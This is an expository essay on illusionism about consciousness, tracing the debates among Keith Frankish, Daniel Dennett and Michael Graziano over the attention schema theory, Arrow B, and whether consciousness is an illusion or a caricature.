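# Michael Graziano and illusionism about consciousness: his exchanges with Keith Frankish and Daniel Dennett

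## What illusionism claims: Frankish and Dennett in 2016

Illusionism is the view in philosophy of mind that conscious experience lacks the special felt quality it seems to have, and that a theory of consciousness should explain why it seems to have one. Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), a philosopher at Tufts University, defended views of this kind for decades. Keith Frankish, a philosopher at the University of Sheffield, proposed the name "illusionism" for them. Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton University, holds the related view that people claim to have subjective experience because the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention.

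Graziano, Frankish and Dennett debated illusionism in a 2016 special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The publisher, Imprint Academic, lists a target article by Frankish, seventeen commentaries (including one each by Dennett and Graziano) and a reply by Frankish. The three resumed the debate in *Cognitive Neuropsychology* in 2020, and Graziano returned to it in 2024.

### The hard problem and the illusion problem

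There is something it is like to taste coffee or stub a toe. Philosophers call this felt side of experience phenomenal consciousness, and the particular feels, such as the bitterness or the throb, phenomenal properties or qualia. While someone drinks coffee, the brain also shifts attention to the cup, classifies the taste and makes the result available for report. The philosopher David Chalmers called the problems of explaining such abilities the "easy" problems of consciousness, and the problem of explaining why any of this processing comes with a feel the hard problem. It seems that one could know everything about the coffee drinker's neurons and still not see why the coffee tastes the way it does, or like anything at all.

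Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, holds that brain processes don't give rise to phenomenal properties, so nobody needs to explain how they do. Instead, researchers need to explain why people are so sure that their experiences have such properties. He calls this the illusion problem. It is a question about the causes of certain judgements and reports, which psychologists and neuroscientists at least know how to approach. Frankish offers no detailed answer in the article and argues only that this is the right problem to work on.

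Illusionists accept that people see things, feel pain and pleasure, and have some awareness of their own mental states. They deny only that these states have a further qualitative ingredient. Eight years later, in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) was still answering critics who misread this as a denial of consciousness itself.

A philosopher's zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a human being but without phenomenal consciousness. Frankish accepts that illusionism makes us all zombies in this technical sense, but he rejects the usual picture of a creature in whom "all is dark inside", in Chalmers's phrase. He thinks that having an inner life like ours just is having a rich set of sensory states, many reactions to them, and a kind of self-awareness that presents them as having a feel. A zombie would have all of that too. People who imagine it as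 dark inside have unknowingly imagined a creature with different powers of introspection.

### Three options, and why Frankish takes the third

Frankish introduces the choice with an example from outside philosophy. Suppose someone appears to move objects by thought alone. One could accept the power as real and revise physics to explain it. One could accept it as real but argue that a known force, such as electromagnetism, explains it. Or one could suspect a trick and try to find out how the performer does it.

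He sorts theories of consciousness in the same way. Radical realists accept phenomenal consciousness and think science can explain it only with major additions, if at all. Dualists, who hold that the mind involves something non-physical, are radical realists. Conservative realists, who include most physicalists, also accept phenomenal consciousness but expect to explain it with the physical sciences more or less as they stand. Illusionists agree with the radicals that phenomenal properties look too strange for existing science to explain, and with the conservatives that science shouldn't be overhauled to accommodate them. They conclude that phenomenal properties don't exist.

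Frankish's main objection to the radicals is that if every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, non-physical feels have no role in causing behavior. This conflicts with our assumption that pain makes us pull away and pleasure draws us back. Zombies would also insist that they are conscious as firmly as we do, since they have the same brains. So if feels are non-physical, we can explain everything people say about them without mentioning them, and what people say is no evidence that the feels exist. Chalmers had already set out this argument without endorsing its conclusion.

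None of this counts against a conservative realist, who can say that the feel of pain is a brain state and causes the scream in the ordinary way. Frankish answers the conservative realist with a different argument, based on a distinction between weak and strong illusionism. Many physicalists already admit that introspection, the mind's access to its own states, misleads us a little. They say that feels are real but that we are wrong to think of them as private, indescribable or independent of everything else in the mind. Frankish calls this weak illusionism. Strong illusionism, which he defends and usually just calls illusionism, is the claim that there are no feels at all.

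Frankish defines a quasi-phenomenal property as a physical property that has no qualitative character but that introspection typically misrepresents as phenomenal. Quasi-phenomenal redness is whatever brain property normally triggers the judgement that one's experience has a reddish feel. It might be a mix of neural features with no simple description. The strong illusionist thinks introspection detects only properties like this. The weak illusionist must say that there is more to a feel than that. Frankish doubts that anything is left once privacy, indescribability and independence are removed, except the tendency to make us judge that a feel is present. If he is right, weak illusionism is no different from strong illusionism.

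In *Illusionism's discontent*, the philosopher Balog replies as a conservative realist. She thinks the strangeness of feels comes from the unusual way we think about them. When we attend to a pain and think "this feeling", the pain itself forms part of the thought. No other concept works like that. The thought therefore gives us a direct grasp of the pain that doesn't depend on knowing its causes or functions, so no amount of brain science will make the connection between brain and feel seem obvious, even if the pain is a brain state. If she is right, the apparent gap between the two is no evidence of illusion.

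Frankish doubts that putting an experience inside a thought would make the thought about that experience. Mixing iron filings into a representation, he argues, wouldn't make it represent iron. Some mechanism would still have to detect the ingredient and pass the information on, and the illusionist can appeal to that mechanism directly. This is a good reply to one part of Balog's account, but it doesn't show that the feels she posits are unreal. Her proposal also weakens the inference from "this looks inexplicable" to "this is an illusion", on which much of Frankish's case depends.

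### The impossible triangle

Frankish illustrates the view with an example from Nicholas Humphrey, a psychologist who also wrote a commentary for the issue. A Penrose triangle is a figure of three solid beams that seem to join into a closed triangle in a way that is impossible in three-dimensional space. Richard Gregory made a solid object that looks like a Penrose triangle from exactly the right angle, but like an ungainly open construction from most others. Humphrey calls this object the Gregundrum and suggests that consciousness depends on a similar kind of brain state, which is unremarkable from outside but seems magical in introspection.

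When you stand in the right spot, your visual system responds to a real object in front of you. If someone swapped that object for an ordinary wooden frame, you would no longer see the impossible triangle. So your perception tracks something, but represents it as having a shape that nothing could have.

In *Not Disillusioned*, his reply to the commentators, Frankish (2016) extends the example to answer James Tartaglia, who had found it implausible that our concepts of feels could represent real properties while getting them so badly wrong. Frankish imagines that we need to tell Gregundra from similar-looking objects. An accurate visual concept wouldn't help, because all that Gregundra have in common is that they produce the illusion. The best test is whether we see an impossible triangle. Our concept of a painful feel might work similarly. It might pick out a mixed collection of physical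 conditions that matter to us and have nothing in common except that they trigger the concept.

This shows that a representation can be useful, reliable and wildly false at the same time. It doesn't show that pain is such a case. Nobody can walk around their own experience as they can walk around the Gregundrum to see the trick. Frankish thinks that looking at the brain from outside is the nearest equivalent, and that the supposed feels don't show up there. But a realist like Balog never expected them to show up as feels from outside, so for her the failure to find them settles little. Accepting illusionism doesn't make the appearance go away, either. Frankish compares it to a visual illusion that persists after one has learned how it works.

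### Dennett's default

In Frankish's summary, Dennett's commentary, *Illusionism as the Obvious Default Theory of Consciousness*, argues that researchers should thoroughly explore the mundane possibility of illusion before turning to exotic theories, especially when those theories make few or no predictions. Dennett made the same point to the philosopher Galen Strawson in a 2018 exchange in The New York Review of Books. He said that people who report seeing a magician cut a lady in half should be advised to put off backwards time travel and "real magic" until they have run out of ordinary explanations. Biology explained reproduction, growth and self-repair without a revolution in science. Dennett allowed that consciousness might turn out to need one, but he didn't think researchers should start there.

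This is hard to fault as an argument about which hypothesis to try first. A realist loses little if others spend twenty years looking for the trick and fail to find it. It is less convincing as a reason to believe illusionism today, because everyone grants that a lady can look sawn in half without being so, whereas realists deny that an experience can seem to have a feel without having one. They therefore deny that there is any mundane possibility to explore. Frankish replies that this assumes the point in dispute. On his view, everyone agrees that we have something we call conscious experience, but it is an open question whether this involves real feels or the illusion of them.

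Balog would reverse the order and put illusionism last. She compares it to the hypothesis that the external world is an illusion, which also fits our data in a way but which nobody adopts until everything else has failed. She thinks belief in feels is at least as basic to how we understand the world as belief in the external world. Both sides recommend caution, but they disagree about which belief it would be reckless to give up.

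Dennett's confidence that ordinary explanations will be enough rests on two ideas he had worked out elsewhere. The older is the user illusion, from his 1991 book *Consciousness Explained*. A computer user drags a file into a folder, though nothing inside the machine looks like a file or a folder. The icons hide the workings and let the user control them. Dennett thinks introspection similarly gives us simplified stand-ins for neural events, which help us manage our own minds but give little insight into how they work. He stressed that the comparison has a limit, because the brain contains no screen and no little user in front of it. The illusion comes from the limited access that many unconscious subsystems have to one another, and it shows up in what the whole person judges and says. Balog objects that nobody who uses a computer believes that files look like their icons. That seems right.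 The comparison shows how a simplification can be useful, but it is less helpful in explaining how everyone could mistake one for the truth.

The other idea is the "hard question", which Dennett (2018) sets against Chalmers's hard problem in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*. Once some content has entered consciousness, he asks, "And then what happens?" What does it cause, enable or change? Dennett had posed the question in 1991 and thought that researchers kept putting it off. In his view, they traced signals inward from the eye or ear to the point where the signals "become conscious" and stopped there, as if someone inside would take over.

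Dennett thinks there is no inner spectator, and he argues for this from how nerves work. The eye converts light into trains of electrical spikes. Nothing further in converts the spikes back into colour, the way a television turns the data on a disc back into a coloured picture. The brain doesn't need such a picture because the circuits that guide behaviour can use the spikes directly. All the noticing, enjoying and recoiling that we attribute to an inner spectator must therefore be the work of many smaller processes, none of which understands the whole. Explaining how they do this would answer the hard question, and Dennett expected the hard problem to disappear gradually as the answers came in.

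He also says there that belief in qualia, understood as properties that brain activity has rather than represents, is a theorist's illusion. Unlike an optical illusion, it comes from bad theory rather than observation. Frankish is more open on this point. He allows that the illusion may lie in our judgements alone, or that the brain may have something like an inner sense that monitors its own activity and misrepresents it.

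### Is an illusion of experience already an experience?

The strongest objection to illusionism, and the first that most people think of, is that it refutes itself. An illusion has to appear to someone, and an appearance is an experience, so an illusion of experience is already an experience. The philosopher John Searle wrote in 1997 that "where consciousness is concerned the existence of the appearance is the reality". A review in *Inference* of Dennett's work makes the same complaint, that if consciousness is an illusion then nothing can appear any way at all. Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, traces the thought to Descartes, who found that he could doubt the existence of his own body but not the contents of his mind.

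Dennett was tired of the objection that the illusion would itself have to be conscious. In a 2015 paper he imagined his readers raising it, and remarked that more charitable readers might have suspected he meant "something rather less daft".

Frankish gives the fuller answer, which depends on what "seem" means. Suppose it seems to me that I am having an experience with a greenish feel. If this means that I am having an inner experience that itself feels greenish, then the feel exists and illusionism is false. But it could mean that my brain represents me as having such an experience, and that I judge and speak accordingly. A representation can be false, and it needn't have the property it represents. Realists may insist that this representation would need a greenish feel of its own to be convincing, but Frankish disagrees. He holds that what it represents depends on its causes and on its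 role in the rest of the mind's processing. He also holds that it needs no inner audience, because many subsystems react to it, none of them conscious in the realist's sense.

Some realists answer that we don't represent our feels at all, at least not at first. Chalmers holds that we are directly acquainted with them, in a way that leaves no room for error. Frankish objects that this certainty would not extend to anything a person says or believes, including the belief that the acquaintance is infallible. To remember a feel, describe it or even think about it, a person has to represent it, and representations can be wrong.

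I think Frankish's reply succeeds against the charge of self-contradiction.

 

Illusionism still has to explain how the brain came to represent a greenish feel, and so vividly, if nothing anywhere has one. Balog argues that our concepts of feels either refer to a wealth of properties that nothing has, which would seem miraculous, or refer to no properties and are meaningless. She suspects that illusionism sounds plausible only because its readers know real feels from their own experience and fill them in without noticing.

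Frankish's most concrete suggestion is that such concepts combine a general idea of a simple, private, directly known quality with an ability to recognise particular brain states when they recur. Together they yield the thought "that kind of feel", much as a believer at a séance might think "that kind of ectoplasm". The believer's thought has a meaning, and something in the room prompts it, though there is no ectoplasm. This answers the charge of meaninglessness fairly well. It does less to explain why the illusion is so gripping, which François Kammerer, a commentator sympathetic to illusionism, thought was the real difficulty. People can understand how other illusions fool them, but they struggle to understand how they could be fooled about consciousness. To explain that, an illusionist needs a specific account of what the brain represents about itself and why, and Graziano proposed one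 in his commentary in the same issue.

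## Graziano's position: experience as a simplified model of attention

Graziano calls the brain's simplified model of its own attention the attention schema, and his account the attention schema theory. A schema, or internal model, is a set of information the brain uses to represent something.

### A robot looking at an apple

In *Consciousness Engineered*, Graziano (2016) introduces the theory by imagining how an engineer might build a robot that says it is aware of an apple and describes its awareness the way people do.

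The first component is a model of the apple. Light enters the robot's eye, and its processors build and keep updating a description of the apple's shape, colour, size and location. The description leaves out most of the physical detail, since a full one would take too much computation. The robot can't yet answer any questions, but some psychologists would already say it has "objective awareness", which means only that it has taken in the information and is processing it.

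Graziano therefore adds a speech interface, which takes in a question, searches the model and puts the result into words. If we ask what is there, the robot answers that there is a round, red apple. If we ask, "Are you aware of the apple?", the search finds nothing, because the model contains information about the apple but none about what awareness is or what "you" refers to. Graziano thinks global workspace theory stops at this stage. The theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for many systems to use it. This would explain how people can report the apple, but not how they can report experiencing it.

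The third component is a model of the self. It includes memories, facts about the robot's character, and a body schema, which represents the body's shape and movements. Now the robot can tell us how tall it is and that it grew up in Buffalo. But if we ask about its mental relationship to the apple, the search fails again, because neither model contains information about that relationship.

The missing connection is attention. Graziano uses the word for a competition among signals in the brain, in which the winners grow stronger and are processed more deeply at the expense of the rest, regardless of where the eyes point. When the apple wins out over the plate and the wall behind it, it has more influence on what the robot does and remembers. The last component is a model of this relationship, which would represent attention as something inside the robot that takes hold of things and lets the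 robot react to them. The model would leave out neurons and competing signals, because the robot can keep track of its attention without knowing about them.

When asked about the relationship again, the robot now answers that it has a "mental possession" of the apple. When asked for the physical properties of this possession, it says it can describe none, and that the possession is an essence inside it that seizes colours and shapes. Its builders know that it is describing the strengthening of certain signals. The robot can't discover this by introspection, because it finds the same incomplete description each time it looks.

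The robot has a speech interface only so that we can question it. Graziano thinks a rat's brain could contain the same models and use them to guide behaviour directly, without any ability to talk or reflect. The apple is also just an example, since people can attend to sounds, memories and thoughts, and a single model of attention would apply to all of them. Graziano thinks this explains why experiences with such different contents seem to share one nature.

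He summarises the argument in four steps:

1. The brain builds internal models of important objects and processes.
2. It therefore builds a model of its own attention.
3. Internal models are never accurate, because accuracy uses up processing resources.
4. A brain that describes its attention on the basis of such a model will therefore not describe a physical mechanism. It will claim to have a subjective experience.

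The second step needs separate evidence, since the brain doesn't model every important process that goes on inside it. The fourth step is also open to doubt, because a description that omits physical details is different from a description of something non-physical. Kammerer pressed this point, asking why people don't simply think of consciousness as something whose size and weight nobody has measured yet.

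Graziano (2019) answers with a comparison in *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious*. When someone taps you on the shoulder, your brain represents the place and pressure of the touch but nothing about its taste. Taste then seems irrelevant to the touch, not unknown, and Graziano thinks physical properties seem irrelevant to experience for the same reason. This explains why it sounds odd to ask how much an experience weighs. It explains less well why many people also think that no physical process could be an experience, since the irrelevance of taste doesn't make touch seem mysterious.

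The same article explains more convincingly why the illusion is so gripping. A girl pretending to be a puppy barks and crawls, but she isn't fooled, because her body schema, eyesight and memories all represent her as a girl. If a scientist could rewrite all of that information, she would believe she was a puppy. Someone might point out that puppies don't understand English, and she might see the logic, but her deeper models would still represent her as a puppy. Graziano thinks we are in the same position about consciousness. The attention schema works automatically, below the level of reasoning, so learning about it doesn't change what we find when we introspect. A realist can accept all this and add that the girl would be having experiences throughout.

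### What the model would be for

Engineers know that a controller usually works better if it has a model of the thing it controls. The brain uses the body schema in this way to control movement. If an anaesthetic stops the schema from registering the position of your arm, you can still move the arm to some degree, but the movement is less steady and easier to knock off course. Graziano proposes that the attention schema helps to control attention in the same way.

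Experiments had already shown that people can attend to something without being aware of it. On Graziano's theory, this happens when the model of attention fails to update. The theory therefore predicts that attention without awareness will still work but be poorly controlled, like the anaesthetised arm.

In *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention*, Webb, Kean and Graziano (2016) tested the prediction on 75 people. On most trials, a white spot flashed for about 50 milliseconds to the left or right of the centre of a screen, and white rings then appeared on both sides to mask it. People saw the spot on 80% of trials when the rings came about 100 milliseconds after it first appeared, but on only 30% when they came after about 50 milliseconds. A slightly tilted line then appeared on one side, and participants pressed a key to indicate which way it leaned. People respond faster to things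 that appear where they are already attending, so the researchers could measure how much attention the spot had drawn by comparing response times for lines on the same side as the spot with those for lines on the opposite side.

The spot drew attention whether or not people saw it, but the pattern differed over five delays, from about 165 to 590 milliseconds after the spot appeared. When the timing let people see the spot, attention to it didn't vary significantly across the delays (p = 0.61). When the mask hid it, attention rose and fell sharply (p = 0.000005). At 270 milliseconds, attention was higher for the hidden spot than for the visible one, so the finding isn't simply that people pay more attention to what they can see.

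The design limits how well the results support the word "stable". Each participant was tested at only one delay, with fifteen people in each group, because testing everyone at every delay would have taken about seven and a half hours per person. The curves therefore connect the averages of different groups and don't follow any one person's attention from moment to moment. The two conditions differed in the timing of the mask as well as in awareness.

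In the second experiment, 75 new participants did the same task, but nobody asked them about the spot, which made it irrelevant. Attention normally shifts away from an irrelevant flash after a moment. It did so at 485 milliseconds when the spot was visible, but not when the mask hid it. The third experiment, with 26 people, used no mask and made the spot so faint that the same person sometimes saw it and sometimes didn't. The spot's contrast had a bigger effect on attention when people were sure they hadn't seen it (p = 0.03), so they may have had less control over their attention in those cases.

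Webb and colleagues reject the objection that people who see a spot can decide how much attention to give it. They argue that the swing away from an irrelevant flash is automatic, and that the third experiment measured attention after only 50 milliseconds, too soon for a decision. This answers the objection well, but it leaves open the possibility that whatever allows the spot to reach awareness also steadies attention, without any model of attention. The researchers say that the results don't prove the theory, but that failed predictions would have cast serious doubt on it.

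In *A conceptual framework for consciousness*, Graziano (2022) reviews further evidence for the theory. In some experiments, people couldn't learn to shift attention in a particular direction away from a cue unless they were aware of the cue. He also reports that artificial neural networks trained to perform simple kinds of spatial attention succeeded only when researchers gave them an attention schema. The network tests are valuable because researchers can add or remove the schema, which they can't do in a person. But a brain might control its attention differently from a small network, so Graziano is too quick to infer that ours must contain an attention schema. The theory has since inspired engineers as well. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) describes a module for managing attention inside transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

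None of this yet concerns experience. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) distinguishes explaining why a model would help control attention from explaining why the information in it should produce everything we associate with consciousness. Graziano's small networks illustrate the difference because they benefit from an attention schema without claiming to mentally possess anything. He connects control to consciousness through an argument about what it takes to make such a claim.

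### Blood flow and Arrow B

Graziano's argument starts from the principle, which he states in 2022, that nobody can believe or claim anything unless their brain contains information to that effect. Someone who hallucinates an apple has the information without the apple, and will insist that an apple is there. Someone whose brain contains no information about an apple won't mention one, even if it is on the table. Likewise, a person who claims to have experiences must have information in their brain that describes them as having experiences.

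Graziano argues that having an experience would not be enough to let a person report it. Some mechanism would also have to detect the experience and encode it in a form that reaches thought and speech. His example is blood flow in the brain, which follows an intricate, constantly changing pattern. Nobody can introspect and report on that pattern, and people know about it only because scientists have studied it.

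Graziano (2024), in *Illusionism Big and Small*, turns this into a challenge to other theories. He calls the hard problem Arrow A, since it concerns the step from neurons to feelings. Arrow B is the reverse step, and concerns how a feeling, once it exists, changes the activity of neurons so that the person can think and say that they have it. This resembles Dennett's question "And then what happens?". The eye has cells that convert light into neural signals, and Arrow B would seem to require cells that do the same for feelings, responding to the feeling itself and not just to the brain activity that gives rise to it. Graziano calls these imaginary cells "consciousness Geiger counters" and thinks they sound like pseudoscience.

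Without Arrow B, a brain could produce an experience that had nothing to do with the person's reports of having one. Graziano thinks most current theories have this problem, including global workspace theory in its simplest form. They specify when experience arises but don't explain how people come to know about it. He adds that even if a theory did explain Arrow B, people would still know their feelings only through a simplified model, so the feelings might be quite unlike what people say about them.

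### Does the theory explain only the claim?

In 2020, several commentators in *Cognitive Neuropsychology* objected that Graziano had explained how a machine thinks and says it is conscious, but not how a brain actually is conscious. Graziano (2020), in *Consciousness and the attention schema*, attributes versions of this objection to David Rosenthal, Rocco Gennaro, Timothy Lane and others. He had said much the same a year earlier, writing that his theory "does not explain how a brain generates a subjective experience".

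Lane (2020), in *Somebody is home*, complains that the theory is "exclusively cognitive" and leaves us with a stubborn false belief in experience but no experience. He grants that people may have mistaken ideas about an ethereal mind, but he thinks experience could be real without being ethereal. As an example of how to study it, he describes patients with severe disorders of consciousness. When they hear their own names, activity changes in part of their brains, and this change helps to distinguish unresponsive patients from minimally conscious ones and to predict who will recover. Lane takes this as a way to investigate a basic sense of self by ordinary scientific means. It shows that researchers needn't begin with anything mysterious, though an illusionist could accept the same measurements.

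Graziano replies that his critics confuse having something with thinking that one has it. They say, "I think I have experience because I do have it," which he calls a logical mistake. In his view, people think they have experience because their brains contain information that describes them as having it. Since the brain's models are always simplified, the consciousness people think they have must differ from whatever they actually have.

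The first part of this reply presents a false choice. By Graziano's own account, I say that I have an arm because my brain contains information about an arm, and it contains that information because I have an arm. Experience could work the same way. The second part is more plausible but doesn't establish his conclusion, since the arm schema is also inaccurate and arms exist. He needs the further claim that attention and the brain's model of it fully account for what people say about experience, leaving nothing for a feel to explain. That argument from economy can be no stronger than the evidence for the attention schema.

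Graziano uses the example of white light to illustrate how his theory would leave less to explain. The visual system represents white as brightness without colour, although white light is a mixture of wavelengths. Physicists don't have to explain how white light loses its colours, because it never does. He argues that neuroscientists likewise don't have to explain how the brain produces an intangible feel. But white light does look white to us, and that appearance is what realists about consciousness want explained.

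A reviewer of the 2024 article asked why anyone needs to be aware of the model. Graziano answered that nobody is aware of it. If the model contained the information that a squirrel lived in his skull, he would believe it and say so, but there would still be no squirrel. He wrote that a brain with the model but without the higher thought needed to reflect on it "would lack an inner feeling, just as we do". So his critics are right that he doesn't explain experience in their sense, because he thinks no such experience exists. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that a machine built on this plan wouldn't be lying when it reported having a mind focused on our words. It would be reporting the contents of its schema, as people do, though those contents could be false.

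### Can a physicalist escape Arrow B?

In 2022 Graziano used the word "mystical" for every theory that presupposes the felt essence behind the hard problem. By 2024 he recognised only two broad classes of explanation, magic and illusionism. The philosopher Tony Cheng, in *Demystifying Consciousness and Non-cognitive Theories of Consciousness*, objects that this misidentifies Graziano's opponents. The hard problem arises because experience seems to resist analysis in terms of what it does, and someone can think it resists such analysis without believing that it is non-physical. Cheng argues that Graziano's real opponents are non-cognitive theorists such as Ned Block, who holds that we are conscious of more than we attend to. Even if Block is wrong, his view does not appeal to magic. Cheng's objection is fair, and it raises the question of whether Arrow B is a problem for someone who thinks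 that a feeling simply is a brain process.

Michael Pitts, who reviewed the 2024 article for the journal, asked on behalf of an imagined reader why the feeling of seeing couldn't be something encoded in the brain's perceptual networks, which other systems then access. Graziano replied that the suggestion could mean two things. If the feeling emerges from the visual cortex and then acts on speech, Arrow B is as puzzling as ever. If the visual cortex encodes information about both the apple and a feeling of seeing it, the proposal could work. He thought this second version was inelegant, because each sense would presumably need its own model of experience, but compatible with illusionism.

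Graziano overlooks the physicalist view that nothing emerges. On that view, the feeling of seeing red is a certain pattern of neural activity, much as lightning is an electrical discharge, so whatever detects the activity detects the feeling. Neurons respond to other neurons all the time, so no special receptors are necessary. When Graziano demands cells that respond to the feeling and not to its physical basis, he assumes that these are two different things, which physicalists of this kind deny.

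The blood-flow example still shows that physicalists who identify a feeling with a brain process must explain why we can report that process and not the many others we know nothing about. But this is a question about how the brain is wired, so it is one of Chalmers's "easy" problems. Balog's suggestion that a pain forms part of the thought about it is one possible answer. These physicalists can therefore escape Arrow B, provided they accept, as weak illusionists do, that introspection may misdescribe the feeling.

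## Is consciousness an illusion or a caricature?

In his commentary for the 2016 special issue, Graziano puts his theory in the same category as illusionism and considers it especially close to Dennett's. He objects only to the word "illusion" and would rather call consciousness a caricature, by which he means a useful but distorted picture of something real.

### The trouble with the word

Graziano objects to the word "illusion" for three reasons. First, most people take an illusion to be something that doesn't exist, so they think the theory leaves nothing in the brain that corresponds to consciousness, whereas on his theory attention does. Second, people think that anyone who has an illusion has been fooled, which suggests that the brain has made an error. Graziano thinks a model that leaves out unnecessary detail is working as it should, and he reserves "illusion" for a mismatch between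 a sensory model and the world that could lead to mistakes in behaviour. Third, people expect an illusion to have someone who experiences it, so calling consciousness an illusion sounds circular. He says illusionists can answer these objections, but he questions choosing a word that forces them to. He makes an exception for the awareness we sense in a ventriloquist's puppet, because the puppet has none.

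Kammerer's commentary, as Frankish summarises it, helps to explain the third complaint. Kammerer suggests that we introspect with an inborn theory of what experiences are. According to this theory, someone who hallucinates a snake is in the same mental state as someone who sees a real one. Someone who hallucinated a pain would likewise be in the same mental state as someone who really has the pain, and so would have it too. Illusionism therefore sounds contradictory in everyday terms, even if it is true. To state it, illusionists need a technical notion of illusion, such as a false representation that the mind reliably produces and that reasoning can't correct.

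Frankish calls Graziano's points excellent and replies by distinguishing two things that illusionists have called illusions. The first is the picture that the brain forms of its own activity, perhaps by means of an attention schema. This picture may be badly distorted, but it carries information that the brain uses to control itself, so the distortion needn't be a fault. Dennett's desktop icons are illusions in this sense. The second is the judgement that we are directly acquainted with an inner world of phenomenal properties. Frankish thinks this judgement is an error, though perhaps a useful one, since Humphrey has argued that belief in a special inner life helps people psychologically and socially. We make the judgement because we can introspect so little of what the brain is doing. Frankish concludes that phenomenal consciousness is "a theoretical illusion built on an introspective caricature".

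This distinction uses Graziano's word, "caricature", for the brain's model and "illusion" for what people conclude from it. It fits Graziano's robot well. The robot's model of attention merely omits the physical mechanisms, and the robot makes a mistake only when it claims that part of itself is non-physical.

Graziano and Frankish may still disagree about how people come to make that mistake. Graziano's robot makes it as soon as someone asks the right question. Pete Mandik, another commentator, objected that few people outside philosophy departments find their experiences strange when they introspect, so there is no systematic illusion to explain. Frankish agrees that introspection alone doesn't produce the judgement. He thinks people must also learn a certain way of talking, which includes attending to how pain feels and imagining zombies. He compares this to the Monty Hall problem, a game-show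 puzzle that fools only people with some grasp of probability. On Frankish's account, people partly learn the illusion, whereas Graziano thinks they get it from a model that the brain builds automatically.

Frankish still keeps the label "illusionism". Humphrey had given it up in the same issue because he thought it was "bad politics" and invited ridicule. Frankish admits that it has unfortunate associations, but he thinks belief in phenomenal properties still leads scientists to ask bad questions, and he wants a name that openly challenges that belief. Graziano worries that readers will dismiss the theory because of its name, while Frankish worries more that they will accept a gentler name and go on believing in phenomenal properties.

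### An arm and a phantom limb

In her review of Graziano's 2019 book *Rethinking Consciousness*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore (2019) thought he was being evasive. Graziano writes in the book that consciousness is something "the brain says it has". Blackmore argues that if people are wrong when they say they have it, the theory is a form of illusionism. Graziano briefly admits this in the book but then distances himself from the label, which he calls "the kiss of death for a theory".

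Blackmore returned to the point in the 2020 exchange, where Graziano and three colleagues had introduced two terms. I-consciousness (i for information) is the physical process that actually takes place in the brain. M-consciousness (m for mysterious) is the experience that people think they have, because the brain's model describes it. In *But AST really is illusionism*, she replies that dictionaries usually define an illusion as something that isn't what it seems, and that Graziano's team describe m-consciousness in exactly this way.

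She also objects to calling the physical process a kind of consciousness, because the felt kind is the one everybody finds puzzling. If information processing gets the same name, readers may suppose that an apple represented in the global workspace is felt before any model describes it. Blackmore is sure Graziano doesn't mean this. She thinks scientists should confront people's intuitions about consciousness, as they did when they showed that the Earth isn't the centre of the universe.

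Graziano answers with an analogy to the brain's model of the arm. The model includes the arm's shape, joints and movement, but leaves out the bones and the points where muscles attach. If a surgeon amputates the arm, the model may persist as a phantom limb, which is an illusion. But a person with two arms who says "I have an arm" isn't under an illusion, however sketchy the model. Likewise, Graziano argues, a person who says "I have awareness" really does have attention. He accepts that every internal model could be called an illusion, since none is perfect, but he thinks the term makes it sound as if the brain were tricking itself and distracts from the model's purpose. He prefers "caricature" because a caricature distorts a real subject and serves a purpose. He doesn't mind if other people call his theory illusionist.

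Graziano defends the term i-consciousness with another comparison, to someone who has lived for years in a house with a picture of it on the living-room wall but has never noticed what the picture shows. He uses the word "consciousness" for both the process and the brain's picture of it because the point of his theory is that the two correspond.

The arm is a good comparison for the parts of the model that are roughly right. You feel that a limb is hanging at your side, and it is. But if your brain also represented the limb as weightless and able to pass through walls, you would have an arm and still be under an illusion about it. Graziano says in the same article that the brain describes attention as a "semi-magical essence", which is much closer to the weightless arm than to the ordinary one. "Caricature" fits the idea that the mind takes hold of things and moves between them, since attention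 does something similar, but Blackmore's word, "illusion", fits the essence better.

### Item 1

By 2024 Graziano had largely accepted the label "illusionism". He dedicated *Illusionism Big and Small* to Dennett, who died that year. In it, he uses "illusionism" as an umbrella term for theories on which consciousness isn't exactly what we think it is, and he calls his own theory "overtly illusionist". In 2020 he had resisted calling every imperfect model an illusion, but he now says a "subtle illusionism" must be true of all the brain's models. He still thinks "caricature" may be the better word for consciousness itself.

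The paper uses the example of a man named Bob, who says that there is a red apple (Item 1) in front of him. Bob's visual system builds a model of the apple (Item 2), which informs his thoughts (Item 3) and then his speech (Item 4). Bob next says that he has a subjective experience of the apple. Graziano traces this claim back through the same steps, from speech to thought to an automatic model that depicts Bob as having an experience. Graziano then asks what that model represents.

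He compares the problem to identifying a house from a photograph that someone has photocopied too many times. The investigator has to find the original building and work out how the copying distorted it. Looking for a flat, smudged house three inches tall would be silly, but concluding that there was no house would also be a mistake.

Graziano considers six candidates for Item 1: a magical essence, nothing at all, integrated information, the global workspace, attention, and a broader process of selective "deep processing" of which the previous three may be different aspects. Each gives a different illusionist theory. Integrated information theory, for example, holds that a system is conscious if its information is integrated in the right way, which on some readings makes everything in the universe slightly conscious. In Graziano's version, the brain builds a simplified model of its own integration,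 and people claim to be conscious because of that model. A rock might contain some integrated information, but without a model of it, the rock would have nothing to do with consciousness. Graziano doubts that the theory's supporters would accept this version. He is also unsure whether neurons could detect integration, or what use a model of it would be.

Graziano says scientists should choose between the candidates by looking for something that can physically affect neurons, that resembles consciousness as people describe it, at least in outline, and that changes when people's reports of consciousness change. They could identify Bob's arm this way if he closed his eyes and described an appendage attached to his right shoulder. He would leave out the blood vessels but mention a joint in the middle, and he would usually say the appendage was up when his arm was up. Graziano argues that attention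 meets all three conditions.

Graziano calls the view that there is no Item 1 "hard illusionism". On this view, Bob's brain contains a model of consciousness that represents nothing, perhaps because he grew up among people who all believed they were conscious. In that case only humans would have the model. Graziano accepts that this is consistent with everything Bob says and does, but he thinks it is unlikely. Evolution shapes brains to model things worth monitoring and predicting, and a model of nothing would waste energy. He also thinks that almost everyone, in every culture, has a similar model, which would be surprising if it were just a mistake.

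The argument from evolution works best against a model that is inborn and useless. It doesn't work against a model that people learn from each other, since evolution wouldn't have built it. The argument from culture does apply to a learned model, but Graziano cites no cross-cultural research for it, and Mandik would dispute that ordinary people find anything mysterious when they introspect. A false model could also be useful. Frankish mentions Humphrey's suggestion that natural selection may have shaped our brains to create the illusion because believing in it benefits us.

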